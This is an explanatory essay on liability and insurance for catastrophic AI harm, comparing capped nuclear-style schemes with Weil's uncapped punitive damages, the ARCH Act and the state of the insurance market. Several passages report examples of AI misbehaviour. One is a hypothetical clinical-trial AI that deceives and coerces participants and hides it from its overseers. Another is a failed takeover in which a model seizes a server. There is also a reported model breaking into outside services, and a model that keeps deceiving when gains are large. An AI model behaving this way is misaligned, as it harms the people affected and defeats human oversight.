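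The draft did not channel liability, because victims could choose between operators and kept any claims they had under product liability or contract law. A frontier developer that hosts and updates its own model would fit the definition of a backend operator fairly well, although product liability law would take priority where it already covered that developer. A company that publishes a model for anyone to download and then stops supporting it might fall outside the definition.

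The caps were €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for serious non-physical harm that causes a verifiable economic loss. The draft applied them to everyone harmed by the same operation of the same system, rather than to each victim, and reduced each person's share in proportion. If the drone crashed into a crowd and seriously injured ten people, they would share €2 million. If a court treated the worm as a single operation, its three million victims would share €1 million, or about 33 cents each.

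Parliament explained that the limits were lower than in product liability law because they concerned harm to one person from one operation, whereas a defect could affect a whole product line. It compared the operator to a car owner and did not want high premiums to hold back research. €2 million is a reasonable sum for a drone that hits one pedestrian, and an insurer could price and pay it. A general-purpose model is closer to the defective product line, because millions of people can use copies with the same fault.

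The draft dealt with larger disasters only in its preamble, which encouraged member states to set up temporary compensation funds if mass damage far exceeded the caps. Parliament opposed a permanent European fund paid for with public money, so victims of a catastrophe would have depended on what their own government decided afterwards.

The draft never became law. The Commission later proposed an AI Liability Directive without these caps, then abandoned it in early 2025 (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, *Catastrophic Liability*, 2025).

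### Other borrowings from Price-Anderson

Kierans and colleagues would use the cap to encourage developers to seek certification from a federal body, which would require them to meet demanding standards for documenting and managing risk. They cite Price-Anderson as evidence that caps can encourage companies to adopt strict safety standards voluntarily. The comparison is loose, because an American reactor owner needs a licence from the NRC whether or not it wants the cap.

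Other writers focus more on who should pay for each layer of losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) recommends that private companies bear the first losses from an AI catastrophe and that the government cover the excess. If the government promised this in advance, it could demand security measures, transparency or premium contributions in return. It would lose that bargaining power if it waited until after a disaster, when refusing to help victims would be politically very difficult. This kind of backstop does not require a cap on the developer's liability.

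CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is more cautious about timing. It advises Congress to prepare a layered backstop for catastrophic losses that hit many insured companies at once, but to introduce it in stages, and it prioritizes collecting the loss data insurers need to set prices. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies*, a law review article, proposes applying the nuclear model much more widely, including to medical software and self-driving cars. Those uses should produce frequent, moderate claims that private insurers can learn to price, so the case for public money is weaker there than for catastrophes.

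### What a defensible scheme would need

The argument for capped liability is strongest if the cap never gives victims less than they could have collected without it. A single dollar figure cannot ensure this, because developers range from start-ups to some of the richest companies. The law could instead set the cap at a fixed sum or the developer's net assets, whichever is greater. Start-ups would then need insurance for far more than they own, and the largest companies would get little protection from the cap. The fixed sum should also rise with inflation, unlike the $560 million cap for small American nuclear reactors.

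The special rules should cover only events that ordinary liability and insurance handle badly, and victims need to know quickly whether the rules apply. It might take years to establish whether total losses had passed a threshold, but an official could decide much sooner whether a model had escaped its developer's control or disabled critical infrastructure. Trout would include near misses. This makes sense if the aim is prevention, because the developer and its insurer would have to respond before anyone suffered a catastrophic loss.

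The insurer has to be independent of the company it insures. Large companies often use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent, but Trout would reject these because they provide no real outside check. A mutual or a compulsory pool of insurers would be better. Neither could easily provide $200 billion, since Trout estimated in 2025 that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. Retrospective premiums from other developers, or public money, would have to supply most of the rest.

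The government would need to commit a specific source of money for damages above the cap before any accident, and charge developers for the risk it takes on. Trout would add an expiry date or a schedule for moving more of the risk back to private companies. If the legislature enacted the cap before this funding, developers would be protected immediately, but victims of the largest accidents would have to rely on a promise of money for damages above the cap.

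## The case for liability without a cap

Gabriel Weil agrees with Trout that developers should be strictly liable and should have to carry insurance, but he rejects the cap. He wants developers to expect to pay for all the harm they risk causing, including catastrophes that would bankrupt them. He would do this mainly through punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation for the victim's actual loss. American courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness.

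### Weil's argument

*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) treats AI risk as a negative externality, meaning harm to people outside a transaction. A developer and its customers gain from a new model, while strangers bear part of the risk. A tax suits carbon dioxide because every tonne does about the same damage and nobody can trace a flood to one car's exhaust. Weil argues that liability suits AI better than a tax does, because the risk from a particular model is hard to measure in advance but victims can often trace the harm to a particular system.

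Weil wants strict liability because he thinks courts ask too narrow a question in negligence cases. After a driver hits a pedestrian, a court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, not whether the trip was worth the risk. He expects courts to ask whether AI companies followed established safety practices, not whether they should have released the model at all. Ramakrishnan disagrees. He cites a Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company is negligent if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. He thinks courts could treat a dangerous model the same way.

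Even strict liability would not make developers pay for the largest harms. Weil argues in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024) that if a model killed a million people, compensation would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any insurance policy, so the developer could pay nothing more for a worse disaster. A larger disaster might also stop the courts from working, and human extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim. Weil suggests that most of the expected harm from AI may lie in disasters like these. If so, a developer could compensate every victim it was able to pay and still pay much less than the expected cost of the risk it had created.

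Weil proposes charging for catastrophic risk when a smaller accident reveals it. He imagines an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people and hides this from its overseers. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm. The jury finds that using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion disaster, an expected cost of $2 billion. The participants would share $10 million in compensation and $2 billion in punitive damages, which adds $20 million to each person's award.

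### How the sums work

Suppose a model causes a $100 million accident, and one in every thousand such accidents would turn into a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected cost of the catastrophe is $1 billion per accident, so a court would award $1 billion in punitive damages and $100 million in compensation. Across a thousand such accidents, developers would pay about $1 trillion in punitive damages, which equals the loss from the one catastrophe that none of them could have paid for.

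This would change which precautions are worth buying. A developer with $50 billion to lose might expect one such accident and be able to halve the chance of the catastrophic version by spending $300 million on tests. The tests would save society $500 million on average. Because the developer can't lose more than its $50 billion, they would save it only about $25 million without punitive damages, and it would skip them. If the tests also halved the punitive award, they would save the developer another $500 million, which is more than the tests cost.

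The right award also depends on how likely the smaller accident was. Suppose that releasing a model brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe but only a 1 in 10 chance of the $100 million accident. An award of $1 billion would then cost the developer $100 million on average, a tenth of the risk. The award would have to be $10 billion. Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* (2024) gives a formula that allows for this:

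S = N × (CP ÷ CT) × (EP ÷ EA)

S is the punitive award to one plaintiff. N is the expected harm from disasters too large to compensate, CP is the plaintiff's own loss, and CT is all the payable harm the developer's conduct was expected to cause. EP measures how far precautions against the plaintiff's kind of injury also reduce the catastrophic risk, and EA is its average across all the injuries. In the second example, CT is a tenth of $100 million, or $10 million, and the formula gives $10 billion. But Weil also suggests that courts could estimate CT by adding up the harm the system had actually done, which would make CT $100 million and reduce the award to $1 billion. A jury would have to estimate the chance of the small accident as well as the chance of the catastrophe to calculate the award correctly.

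### What a cap would do to the scheme

The $560 million liability cap that still applies to small American reactors would cut the $1.1 billion award by about half. After $100 million in compensation, $460 million would remain for punitive damages, less than half the expected cost of the catastrophe.

A $100 billion cap would not affect that award, but it would protect the developers of much more dangerous models. If one accident in five would have become a $1 trillion catastrophe, the punitive damages should be $200 billion. With the cap, a rich developer would gain nothing by reducing the chance from one in two to one in five, because it would owe $100 billion either way.

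A bar on punitive damages would defeat Weil's scheme however high the cap. The developer would pay $100 million for the accident and nothing for the risk of the catastrophe. Trout wants his special rules to cover near misses, so the accidents Weil relies on would fall under the capped regime. A legislature could cap compensation and leave punitive damages outside the cap, but developers and insurers would then lose the known maximum that makes a cap attractive to them.

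Weil also thinks that Price-Anderson is the wrong precedent for AI. Regulators know how to make a reactor safe, so they can require precautions that an owner with capped liability might neglect. They couldn't do this for AI developers, because nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. In his view, the nuclear model makes sense only if the main purpose of liability is to compensate victims. Trout relies on insurers to press developers for safety where losses fall below the cap, and would charge developers for the risk of larger disasters through a government fee on training runs.

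### Trout's objections and Weil's answers

That fee and Weil's punitive damages are alternative ways to charge for the same risk, and Trout gives four reasons to prefer the fee. One is that Weil's use of punitive damages would be unprecedented. It might violate the constitutional right to due process, and it would require changing doctrine across all of tort law.

Weil concedes much of this. Courts have been reluctant to let punitive damages greatly exceed compensation, and in his clinical trial they are 200 times as large. He told AXRP that courts would probably not make the change on their own. Polinsky and Shavell, scholars he calls much more prestigious than himself, had already argued that punitive damages should make up for harms that escape liability, and courts did not follow them. He would rely on a statute, which could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness and give developers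 advance notice. In a later podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Liability for AI Harms*, he added that courts cannot announce a rule until a case arrives, and that this may be too late if AI advances quickly. But he admits that when legislatures change tort law, they almost always limit liability, though some senators now want to extend it.

Trout also doubts that courts would find enough small accidents related to the catastrophic risks. Weil suggests a failed takeover as an example, in which a model cheats people out of money and seizes control of a server before engineers shut it down. Porcaro describes an OpenAI model that broke into outside services during testing, which shows that AI systems sometimes escape control without causing a catastrophe. Weil points out that the accidents need not happen, as long as developers expect them and take precautions.

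The expected frequency of near misses still limits what the scheme can achieve. If a developer can pay $50 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, punitive damages can cover catastrophes of up to $50 trillion. If there are only ten near misses for every catastrophe, they can cover up to $500 billion, half the damage in the example. Weil says that if near misses turn out to be rare, governments may need a backstop, such as requiring official approval before release, as the United States does for new drugs.

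Trout's third objection is that courts' estimates of catastrophic risk would be improvised and erratic, and would ignore much of the available information. Weil replies that every safety policy rests on an estimate of the risk, and that a jury at least knows how the system failed. He accepts large errors as long as juries are not biased in one direction, because developers will respond to the average award. Developers will do so only if they can pay the largest awards. If juries awarded nothing half the time and $200 billion the other half, the average award would be $100 billion, but a developer with $50 billion would expect to pay only $25 billion.

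The jury would also have to judge the risk as a reasonable developer should have seen it when training or releasing the model. Jurors could treat the accident as evidence of what the developer should have known, but could not assume that the developer should have foreseen the accident itself. This distinction is hard for jurors who have just heard from the victims. To limit their discretion, the economist Robin Hanson proposed a fixed formula based on how many items on a checklist of dangerous features an accident involved. Weil finds this formula arbitrary, although he would let a legislature impose a good one.

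Finally, Trout argues that punitive damages would give developers only a vague signal about which risks to reduce, and that developers might prefer to spend their money on lawyers. Weil partly answers this in his general case against taxes on AI. He says that nobody can yet measure a model's risk before its release, and that if officials could, they could forbid the dangerous models. But Trout's fee doesn't need a precise measurement, only an expert estimate that is better than a jury's. Neither Trout nor Weil has shown whether experts or juries would estimate the risk more accurately.

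### Hiding the near misses

Weil himself has raised the further problem that developers might eliminate the small accidents without reducing the catastrophic risk. For example, a company could train a model to stop committing petty frauds that victims notice, but the model might still deceive people when the gain was much larger. The company would face fewer lawsuits, and the public would lose the warnings that the petty frauds had provided.

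The formula prevents some of this. If a developer halves the number of small accidents but leaves the catastrophic risk unchanged, the punitive damages for each remaining accident double. Weil admits that this protection fails if the developer eliminates the small accidents, because then nobody can sue.

The last part of the formula, EP, is also meant to help. If precautions that halve an injury also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they reduce the catastrophic risk by only 10%, EP is 0.2. Suppose that half of the $100 million loss came from deception, with an EP of 1, and half from arithmetic mistakes, with an EP of 0.2. The average is 0.6, so the victims of deception would receive about $833 million of the $1 billion and the victims of arithmetic mistakes about $167 million. Developers would have more reason to prevent deception than arithmetic mistakes. The calculation depends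 on whether someone can measure EP, and Weil has asked AI safety researchers to develop methods for doing so.

A developer could also keep its near misses secret. Ramakrishnan warns that tort liability in general discourages developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. Weil's proposal could make this worse, because an internal report that an accident had nearly become a catastrophe might cost the company $1 billion in court.

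### The ARCH Act

The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, takes a simpler approach. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from AI, published it in July 2026 as a model bill for American states to adopt.

The bill applies to catastrophic harm, which means any of the following:

- at least 100 deaths
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
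- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage

Victims can add up deaths and injuries over twelve months, so nine deaths a month for a year would be enough to qualify. The $300 billion worm would also qualify because it disrupted hospitals and payment systems.

The bill makes only frontier developers liable, defined as companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and that develop or control a general-purpose model capable of catastrophic harm. The computing figure is in brackets so that each state can choose its own. The bill declares the training and release of such models abnormally dangerous and makes the developer strictly liable. The developer cannot defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly.

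If several frontier developers contributed to a model, they are jointly and severally liable. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers needed to run or modify it, is liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm.

The bill channels only its new strict claim to developers. It exempts deployers, cloud hosts, users and universities from that claim, but victims keep every claim they have under other law. A hospital that used a model carelessly could still face a negligence suit, so businesses other than developers would continue to need their own insurance.

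The bill sets no cap on damages and requires no insurance. Victims can sue individually or as a class within six years of discovering the injury, and a developer cannot use its terms of service to force them into arbitration. A state attorney general can also seek civil penalties of up to $5 million per violation, with no maximum if critical infrastructure is damaged.

Another clause cancels any contract that requires someone else to indemnify a frontier developer, that is, to pay its liability under the bill. The institute's summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), explains that developers use such contracts to pass liability to small businesses that can't test or fix the model. The clause is badly drafted, because a liability insurance policy is also a contract to indemnify. A court might exempt insurers, since the bill's findings mention only downstream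 businesses, but a state that adopted the bill should exempt them expressly.

The ARCH Act's high threshold keeps it from doing what Weil wants. A $100 million accident would fall below the threshold unless it also killed or injured many people or disrupted infrastructure. The victims would have to rely on existing law, including the usual rules on punitive damages, and the developer would pay nothing extra for having risked a catastrophe. Rhode Island's Senate Bill 358, which Weil helped to design, would cover smaller harms. Weil (2025) explains in *The Case for AI Liability* that the bill would make the developer liable for conduct by a model that would count as a tort if a person did it, unless the user or a company that modified the model intended that conduct or could have foreseen it.

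### Fairness to the victims

There is also a moral case against caps. Unhappy customers can demand compensation from an AI company or switch to a competitor. Weil points out that outsiders have no such leverage. The worm's three million victims had bought nothing from the developer, had not agreed to the risk, and did not share in the profits.

A cap can make victims or taxpayers pay for a developer's mistake. Suppose a developer worth $400 billion caused a $300 billion loss. Without a cap, its shareholders would bear the full loss. With a $100 billion cap, they would keep $200 billion that the victims would otherwise have received. If the American government paid the victims that $200 billion instead, it would cost about $1,500 per household.

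A cap is also worth most to the most dangerous companies. A developer whose models could never do more than $100 billion of damage gains nothing from a $100 billion cap. Trout defends caps partly because AI benefits many people who never pay for it. Weil would reward those benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, while still making developers pay for the harm they cause. This is the better policy where it is possible, because it can direct support to useful work instead of to the companies that might do the most damage.

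The fairness argument is much weaker if the cap is fully insured and exceeds what the company could pay, because victims then receive more than they would without the cap. The objection is to caps that let shareholders keep money while victims go unpaid, so a cap that never fell below the developer's net assets would largely avoid it.

### What happens when the developer cannot pay

Weil concedes that unlimited liability would not make unlimited money available. Under his scheme, the punitive damages would go to the victims of earlier, smaller accidents, not to the victims of a later catastrophe. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) suggests diverting part of the damages into a fund, but the fund would be for AI safety. He thinks the main purpose of liability for private companies is deterrence, and he told the podcast AXRP that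 compensation is "a happy byproduct".

Insolvency can also weaken the deterrent. If one accident in ten would have become a $1 trillion catastrophe, the punitive damages should be about $100 billion, but a developer with $50 billion could not pay them. The scheme therefore works best for catastrophes that are large but unlikely, and it undercharges developers whose models are very likely to cause one. Holding several companies jointly liable would help only a little, since Weil estimates that it would raise the largest payable loss less than tenfold. Some scholars would go further and make rival developers share the damages.

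His remedy is compulsory insurance, with the required coverage increasing with a model's dangerous capabilities. A regulator would estimate the worst harm the model could do. The developer could release the model only if it found an affordable policy for that amount or persuaded investors to provide the capital. This would also restrain a company that expected no near misses, since its insurer might be more cautious.

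If the regulator required $1 trillion of insurance cover and the largest policies were about $10 billion, the requirement would effectively ban the model unless investors could supply the rest. Weil instead proposes treating harm above roughly the largest policy available today as uninsurable and charging for it through punitive damages. If a developer managed to buy $100 billion of cover, the threshold would rise to that amount.

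The ARCH Act has no such requirement, so it would give a judgment-proof developer no extra reason to guard against the largest disasters.

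## Whether a cap weakens the incentive to take care

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, set out the economics of the judgment-proof company in a simple model. A company spends x on care, and its chance of causing an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. If the accident does harm h, the expected cost to society is

x + p(x) × h

The efficient level of care makes this total as small as possible. Any further spending would cost more than the harm it prevented. But a strictly liable company with assets y will minimise a different total:

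x + p(x) × (y or h, whichever is smaller)

A company spends too little on precautions if its assets are smaller than the harm it could cause. A liability cap lower than both the assets and the harm has the same effect, because the cap is then the most the company can lose. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan's *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers* therefore classes the first case, known as the judgment-proof problem, as a kind of cap.

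A judgment-proof company also engages in too much risky activity. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million of assets deciding whether to build a reactor that could cause billions of dollars of damage. The utility may build it even if the risk outweighs the savings over a coal plant, and may then take too little care in training the operators. Regulators can order better training, but a utility that obeys them still doesn't pay for all the remaining risk, so it still has too much reason to build.

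Compulsory insurance can help with both problems. Judgment-proof companies have little reason to insure voluntarily. A person with $30,000 who might owe $100,000 would spend seven-tenths of the premium for full cover on losses that he could never have paid himself. Shavell finds that if the law makes him buy the policy anyway, he will take efficient care if the insurer can see how careful he is and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't, he will take no care at all, because the policy covers his whole liability and his conduct doesn't affect the premium.

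According to Logue's *Solving the Judgment-Proof Problem* (1994), insurers can tie premiums to a customer's conduct by looking at its safety features or its past claims. For AI catastrophes, insurers would have to rely on safety features such as testing, containment and security.

### A worked example

If a model has a 1% chance of causing a $500 billion accident, a precaution that cuts the chance to 0.5% prevents $2.5 billion of harm on average. The precaution is therefore worth taking whether it costs $0.8 billion or $1.5 billion. Whether a strictly liable developer takes it depends on how much the developer stands to lose.

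| Developer | Sum at stake | Saving from the precaution | Buys at $0.8 billion? | Buys at $1.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion of assets, no insurance | $50 billion | $0.25 billion | No | No |
| $50 billion of assets, insured to a $200 billion cap, premiums track risk | $200 billion | $1 billion | Yes | No |
| The same, but premiums ignore conduct | None | None | No | No |
| $1 trillion of assets, no cap | $500 billion | $2.5 billion | Yes | Yes |
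| $1 trillion of assets, $200 billion cap | $200 billion | $1 billion | Yes | No |

A cap with insurance can therefore raise care among developers with assets below the cap and lower it among richer ones. The increase among poorer developers comes from the insurance. If the law required the same $200 billion policy but left liability unlimited, the poorer developer could also lose its own $50 billion, and the precaution would save it about $1.25 billion instead of $1 billion.

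Insurance with premiums that ignore conduct could be worse than no insurance. Without a policy, the poorer developer would at least buy precautions costing less than $250 million. One remedy, which Weil prefers, is a policy that pays only after the developer has lost everything it owns. The developer would then still have its own money at stake, less the premium.

The cap also affects which models the richer developer releases. If the developer buys the $0.8 billion precaution, releasing a model costs it an average of $3.3 billion without the cap and $1.8 billion with it, including damages. With the cap, the developer would therefore release a model that earned $2 billion, even though the precaution and the expected harm together cost society $3.3 billion. The release would be a net loss to society unless people other than the developer gained at least $1.3 billion from the model. Trout thinks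 such benefits are common, and if he is right, some of these extra releases are worth having.

Strict liability can itself weaken care when a developer is partly judgment-proof. Under a negligence rule, a developer that takes the required precautions owes nothing, but under strict liability it only becomes less likely to have to pay. If courts would find it negligent to omit the $0.8 billion precaution, any developer with more than $80 billion would buy it to avoid a 1% chance of losing everything. Under strict liability, the precaution would be worth buying only for a developer with more than $160 billion, because it removes only half the risk. Moving from negligence to strict liability could therefore reduce care among uninsured developers with between $80 billion and $160 billion. Negligence loses this advantage if courts don't know which precautions to require, which is likely with a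 new technology.

A legislature could avoid relying on insurers by requiring developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that the best insurance requirement beats the best asset requirement if insurers can observe how much care a company takes. If they can't, an asset requirement may be better, because it leaves the company's own money at risk. But it also shuts out poorer companies whose projects are worth the risk. A requirement of $200 billion would limit frontier AI development to a few of the world's richest companies.

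### Which developers are richer than the cap

In mid-2025, Trout concluded that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, whose market values were in the low trillions of dollars, could all pay a $20 billion claim, but that many start-ups probably could not. He was unsure about OpenAI, then valued at $300 billion, and Anthropic, at about $60 billion. Both were losing money, but either might have been able to raise more capital.

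Anthropic has since raised $65 billion, in a late May 2026 round that valued it at $965 billion, above OpenAI for the first time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). That round alone raised more than three times the claim that Trout had considered.

Victims may be able to collect far less than a company's valuation. Trout points out that the start-ups' main assets are software, reputation and staff. Software and a brand may fetch little in a bankruptcy, and the staff can leave, since California does not enforce agreements that stop them from joining a competitor. But if a $500 billion judgment bankrupted a company worth $965 billion, its shareholders would lose almost everything, even if victims recovered only a fraction of the award. The valuation is therefore the better measure of the company's incentive to take care, while the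 assets that victims could seize and sell matter more for compensation.

Insurance adds little to either figure. According to Trout, a developer's existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, radiological harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and their limit for a single claim is much lower than their limit for a whole year's claims. They might pay nothing for the worm that shut down hospitals and payment systems.

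On these figures, a $200 billion cap would weaken the incentives of the largest developers. In the $500 billion accident, Anthropic's shareholders, like Alphabet's, would lose $200 billion instead of $500 billion. Trout's 2024 defence of a cap therefore fails for these companies.

The cap would have the opposite effect on a company such as the French developer Mistral, which in 2025 was worth about $6 billion and had sales running at about $30 million a year. If it built a model as dangerous as the one in the example, insurance priced according to the risk would cost at least $1 billion a year. The insurance requirement would mainly reduce Mistral's activity by keeping it from building such a model. Shavell argues that this need not stop a worthwhile business, because a company can borrow against its expected profits to pay the premium. But investors would refuse to fund the premium if they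 expected the model to earn less than that, and they would not count public benefits that brought in no revenue.

### Subsidiaries and contractors

A rich developer can also keep most of its assets out of reach of lawsuits. The law professor Lynn LoPucki describes how a business can split into two companies linked by contracts: an operating company, which does the risky work and faces the lawsuits, and an owning company, which holds the assets. An AI developer could put its research laboratory in a subsidiary with $10 billion and keep its data centres, patents and cash in the parent company. The precaution would then save the subsidiary $50 million, however rich the parent was.

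LoPucki argues that American courts cannot treat the two companies as one when victims try to collect, and that large businesses of any type can use this structure. Schwarcz, a law professor at Duke University, replied that unrelated companies will rarely use it in deals with each other, because of taxes, bad publicity and the risk of personal or criminal liability. He accepts that owners have a reason to split up their own companies, but he thinks bankruptcy, corporate, tort and criminal law already control the practice well.

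The oil industry provides some evidence about a similar tactic, hiring contractors with few assets to do dangerous work. *Liability and organizational choice* (2002) found that oil companies did this less after the Exxon Valdez spill led to heavier liability. It explains that a nearly insolvent contractor takes less care, and that the extra accidents can cost the company more than it saves by hiring the contractor. This is mildly reassuring, but a developer that set up a subsidiary would still control the laboratory and could choose which precautions to keep.

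Compulsory insurance would close much of this gap, since the subsidiary would need a $200 billion policy whatever it owned. The law could also make the parent liable, and Shavell expects a parent that can observe its subsidiary's care to require the subsidiary to take more care. A cap that rose with the developer's net assets would have to count the assets of the whole corporate group. Otherwise the richest developers could set their own cap through how much they left in the subsidiary.

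### Rivals and governments

Another approach is to make the other frontier companies pay for any damage from a catastrophe that the responsible company cannot cover. Friedman (2025) proposes this in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, with riskier companies paying more. In the simplest version, the others would pay only after the responsible company had run out of money, so that company's incentive to take care would not change. The poorer developer in the example would still save only $0.25 billion by taking the precaution.

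But its rivals would save $2.25 billion between them, because they would owe the other $450 billion. They would have good reason to press for the precaution, or even pay for it. With five rivals of equal size, each would save $0.45 billion, so none would pay the $0.8 billion alone and they would have to act together. Friedman suggests safety agreements, shared tools and outside audits, with an exemption from antitrust law if necessary.

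He also considers rescuing a company before it fails, for example if it were close to a breakthrough in safety research. The prospect of rescue would weaken the company's incentive to be careful, and almost any developer in trouble could say that its research was too important to lose.

Governments have the same difficulty. Trout uses the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that follows when a company expects public help. He thinks AI catastrophes could be large enough to require an emergency response, and that both American parties increasingly see the industry as critical to the economy and national security. If the developer with $1 trillion expected the government to pay $300 billion of the damage, it would have $200 billion at stake, just as it would under a cap.

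Public help has this effect when it leaves shareholders with money they would otherwise have lost, as the plan to keep TEPCO's shares on the stock exchange did. But if the government paid the victims and then recovered the money from the developer, shareholders would still bear the loss. And if the developer had already lost everything, further payments to victims would not affect its incentives. Trout found that public help that protected shareholders was quite limited after the Deepwater Horizon spill, although the companies responsible relied on the government's emergency services. He adds that an AI disaster might provoke harsh regulation instead of a rescue.

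### If an accident would ruin the developer anyway

Customers might abandon a developer after a catastrophe, and regulators might shut it down. If the $1 trillion developer would lose $600 billion of its value this way, whatever a court decided, then with a $200 billion cap it would still stand to lose $800 billion. The precaution would save it $4 billion, so it would pay the $1.5 billion. Removing the cap would raise the saving to $5 billion, but that would only change its decision about precautions costing between $4 billion and $5 billion. Those cost more than the $2.5 billion of harm they prevent, so in this case the cap does not discourage any precaution worth taking.

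The risk to a developer's reputation gives it a reason to take care, but this depends on people knowing which company caused the accident and on customers having somewhere else to go. Some of the damage to reputation would also fall on competitors, and a developer has no reason to count its rivals' losses when it decides how careful to be. Trout notes that Three Mile Island and Fukushima set back the whole nuclear industry in their countries.

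The fear of ruin can also make a developer less careful. Trout draws on a model by Evans and Gilpatric in which a company wants to survive so that it can earn future profits. The company may take more care than is efficient if lawsuits are the main threat to its survival, but even less care than an ordinary judgment-proof company if the main threat is weak profits. Trout thinks AI start-ups worry more about falling behind their competitors than about rare disasters.

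This pressure could outweigh even uncapped liability. If delaying a model's release to take a precaution added one percentage point to the chance that a company worth $965 billion would lose everything to a rival, the delay would cost shareholders almost $10 billion on average. Under uncapped liability, the precaution would save them only $2.5 billion in expected damages from the $500 billion accident. Trout now considers competition and overconfidence at least as important as the judgment-proof problem, which he emphasised in 2024. He doubts that the heads of OpenAI or xAI would act much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash for accidents.

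### Whether care stops responding at $200 billion

In 2024, Trout argued that a cap much above $200 billion would probably reduce activity without producing more care. Shavell's model does not imply any such limit, because a company with more at stake will take more precautions as long as better ones are available.

Suppose the $500 billion accident has a 1% chance of happening, and each further $0.8 billion spent on safety halves the remaining chance. With $200 billion at stake, the first halving reduces the developer's expected loss by $1 billion and the second by $0.5 billion, so the developer pays for only the first. With the full $500 billion at stake, the reductions are $2.5 billion and $1.25 billion, so it pays for both. Removing the cap would therefore cut the chance of the accident from 0.5% to 0.25%. Trout's claim would hold if the second halving cost more than $1.25 billion, or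 if nobody knew how to achieve it.

The second possibility is realistic for very capable models, but developers can also pay for research into new precautions. Trout cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to be a higher priority. This suggests that useful work remains, but it does not suggest that a larger potential liability would persuade companies to fund it.

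Where developers really have run out of precautions, they can reduce the risk only by postponing or cancelling a dangerous model. A fall in activity above $200 billion would then be partly a benefit. The distinction between care and activity is also less clear for AI than for a reactor, since a developer that holds back a model for six months of testing is both taking more care and releasing fewer models.

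No direct evidence supports Trout's $200 billion figure. Trout cites studies of environmental damage as strong evidence that judgment-proof companies take too little care, and as showing that compulsory insurance can help. Those studies support the lower half of the worked example, in which companies cannot pay for the harm they do, but they don't show how a company worth $1 trillion would respond if its potential liability rose from $200 billion to $500 billion. BP's settlement was about a tenth of $200 billion, and TEPCO's payments were less than half of it.

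Trout's doubts about the $80 billion cash requirement suggest that, beyond a much lower figure, having more money at stake might not make developers more careful. If so, a cap would do little harm to safety, but premiums would not improve it much, and insurers could make developers safer only by inspecting them and refusing to cover dangerous models.

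## Whether insurers would carry the risk and make developers safer

An insurer can inspect a developer, or refuse to cover a dangerous model, only if it is willing to insure developers. In 2026 most American insurers were trying to cover less AI risk.

### The market in 2026

American insurers often need approval from state regulators before they change a standard policy. By April 2026, regulators had approved more than 80% of large insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies, according to a news report that CSIS cites. More than 60 insurers filed for such exclusions in 2026. Most used standard wording from a company that drafts policy forms for the industry, but W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a business could lose cover for a claim just because the plaintiff's complaint mentioned AI.

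Insurers do not always use an exclusion once they have permission. AIG, for example, says it has no current plans to do so. But Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, warned insurance brokers that by November exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, and that most customers had not checked whether their policies had changed.

Many older policies neither include nor exclude AI, which insurers call silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may sit in such policies, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. American courts tend to favour the customer when a policy is ambiguous, but customers cannot rely on this. In February 2026 a Delaware judge ruled that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against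 thousands of claims about social media addiction. The law firm Fenwick says insurers are also narrowing each type of policy separately, so a business with several policies may find that none covers all of an AI loss.

Insurers offer developers little cover. OpenAI has reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, a thousandth of the damage from the $300 billion worm. Specialist AI insurers offer between $25 million and $50 million per customer. Anthropic's insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, and the company warned investors in its stock market filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*).

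Insurers have more money than this, but not enough to cover the worm's damage. Trout puts the spare capital behind all American property and casualty insurance at about $1.1 trillion. The worm alone would use up more than a quarter of it, and the same capital has to cover hurricanes, fires and car crashes. After talking to insurers, Trout concluded that a few would sell a developer a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, at a yearly price of 6% to 10% of the sum insured. That is at least twenty times the average rate for an American nuclear site. A large developer could easily afford the $30 million to $50 million a year that a $500 million policy would cost, but Trout expects insurers would refuse to sell much more cover than that.

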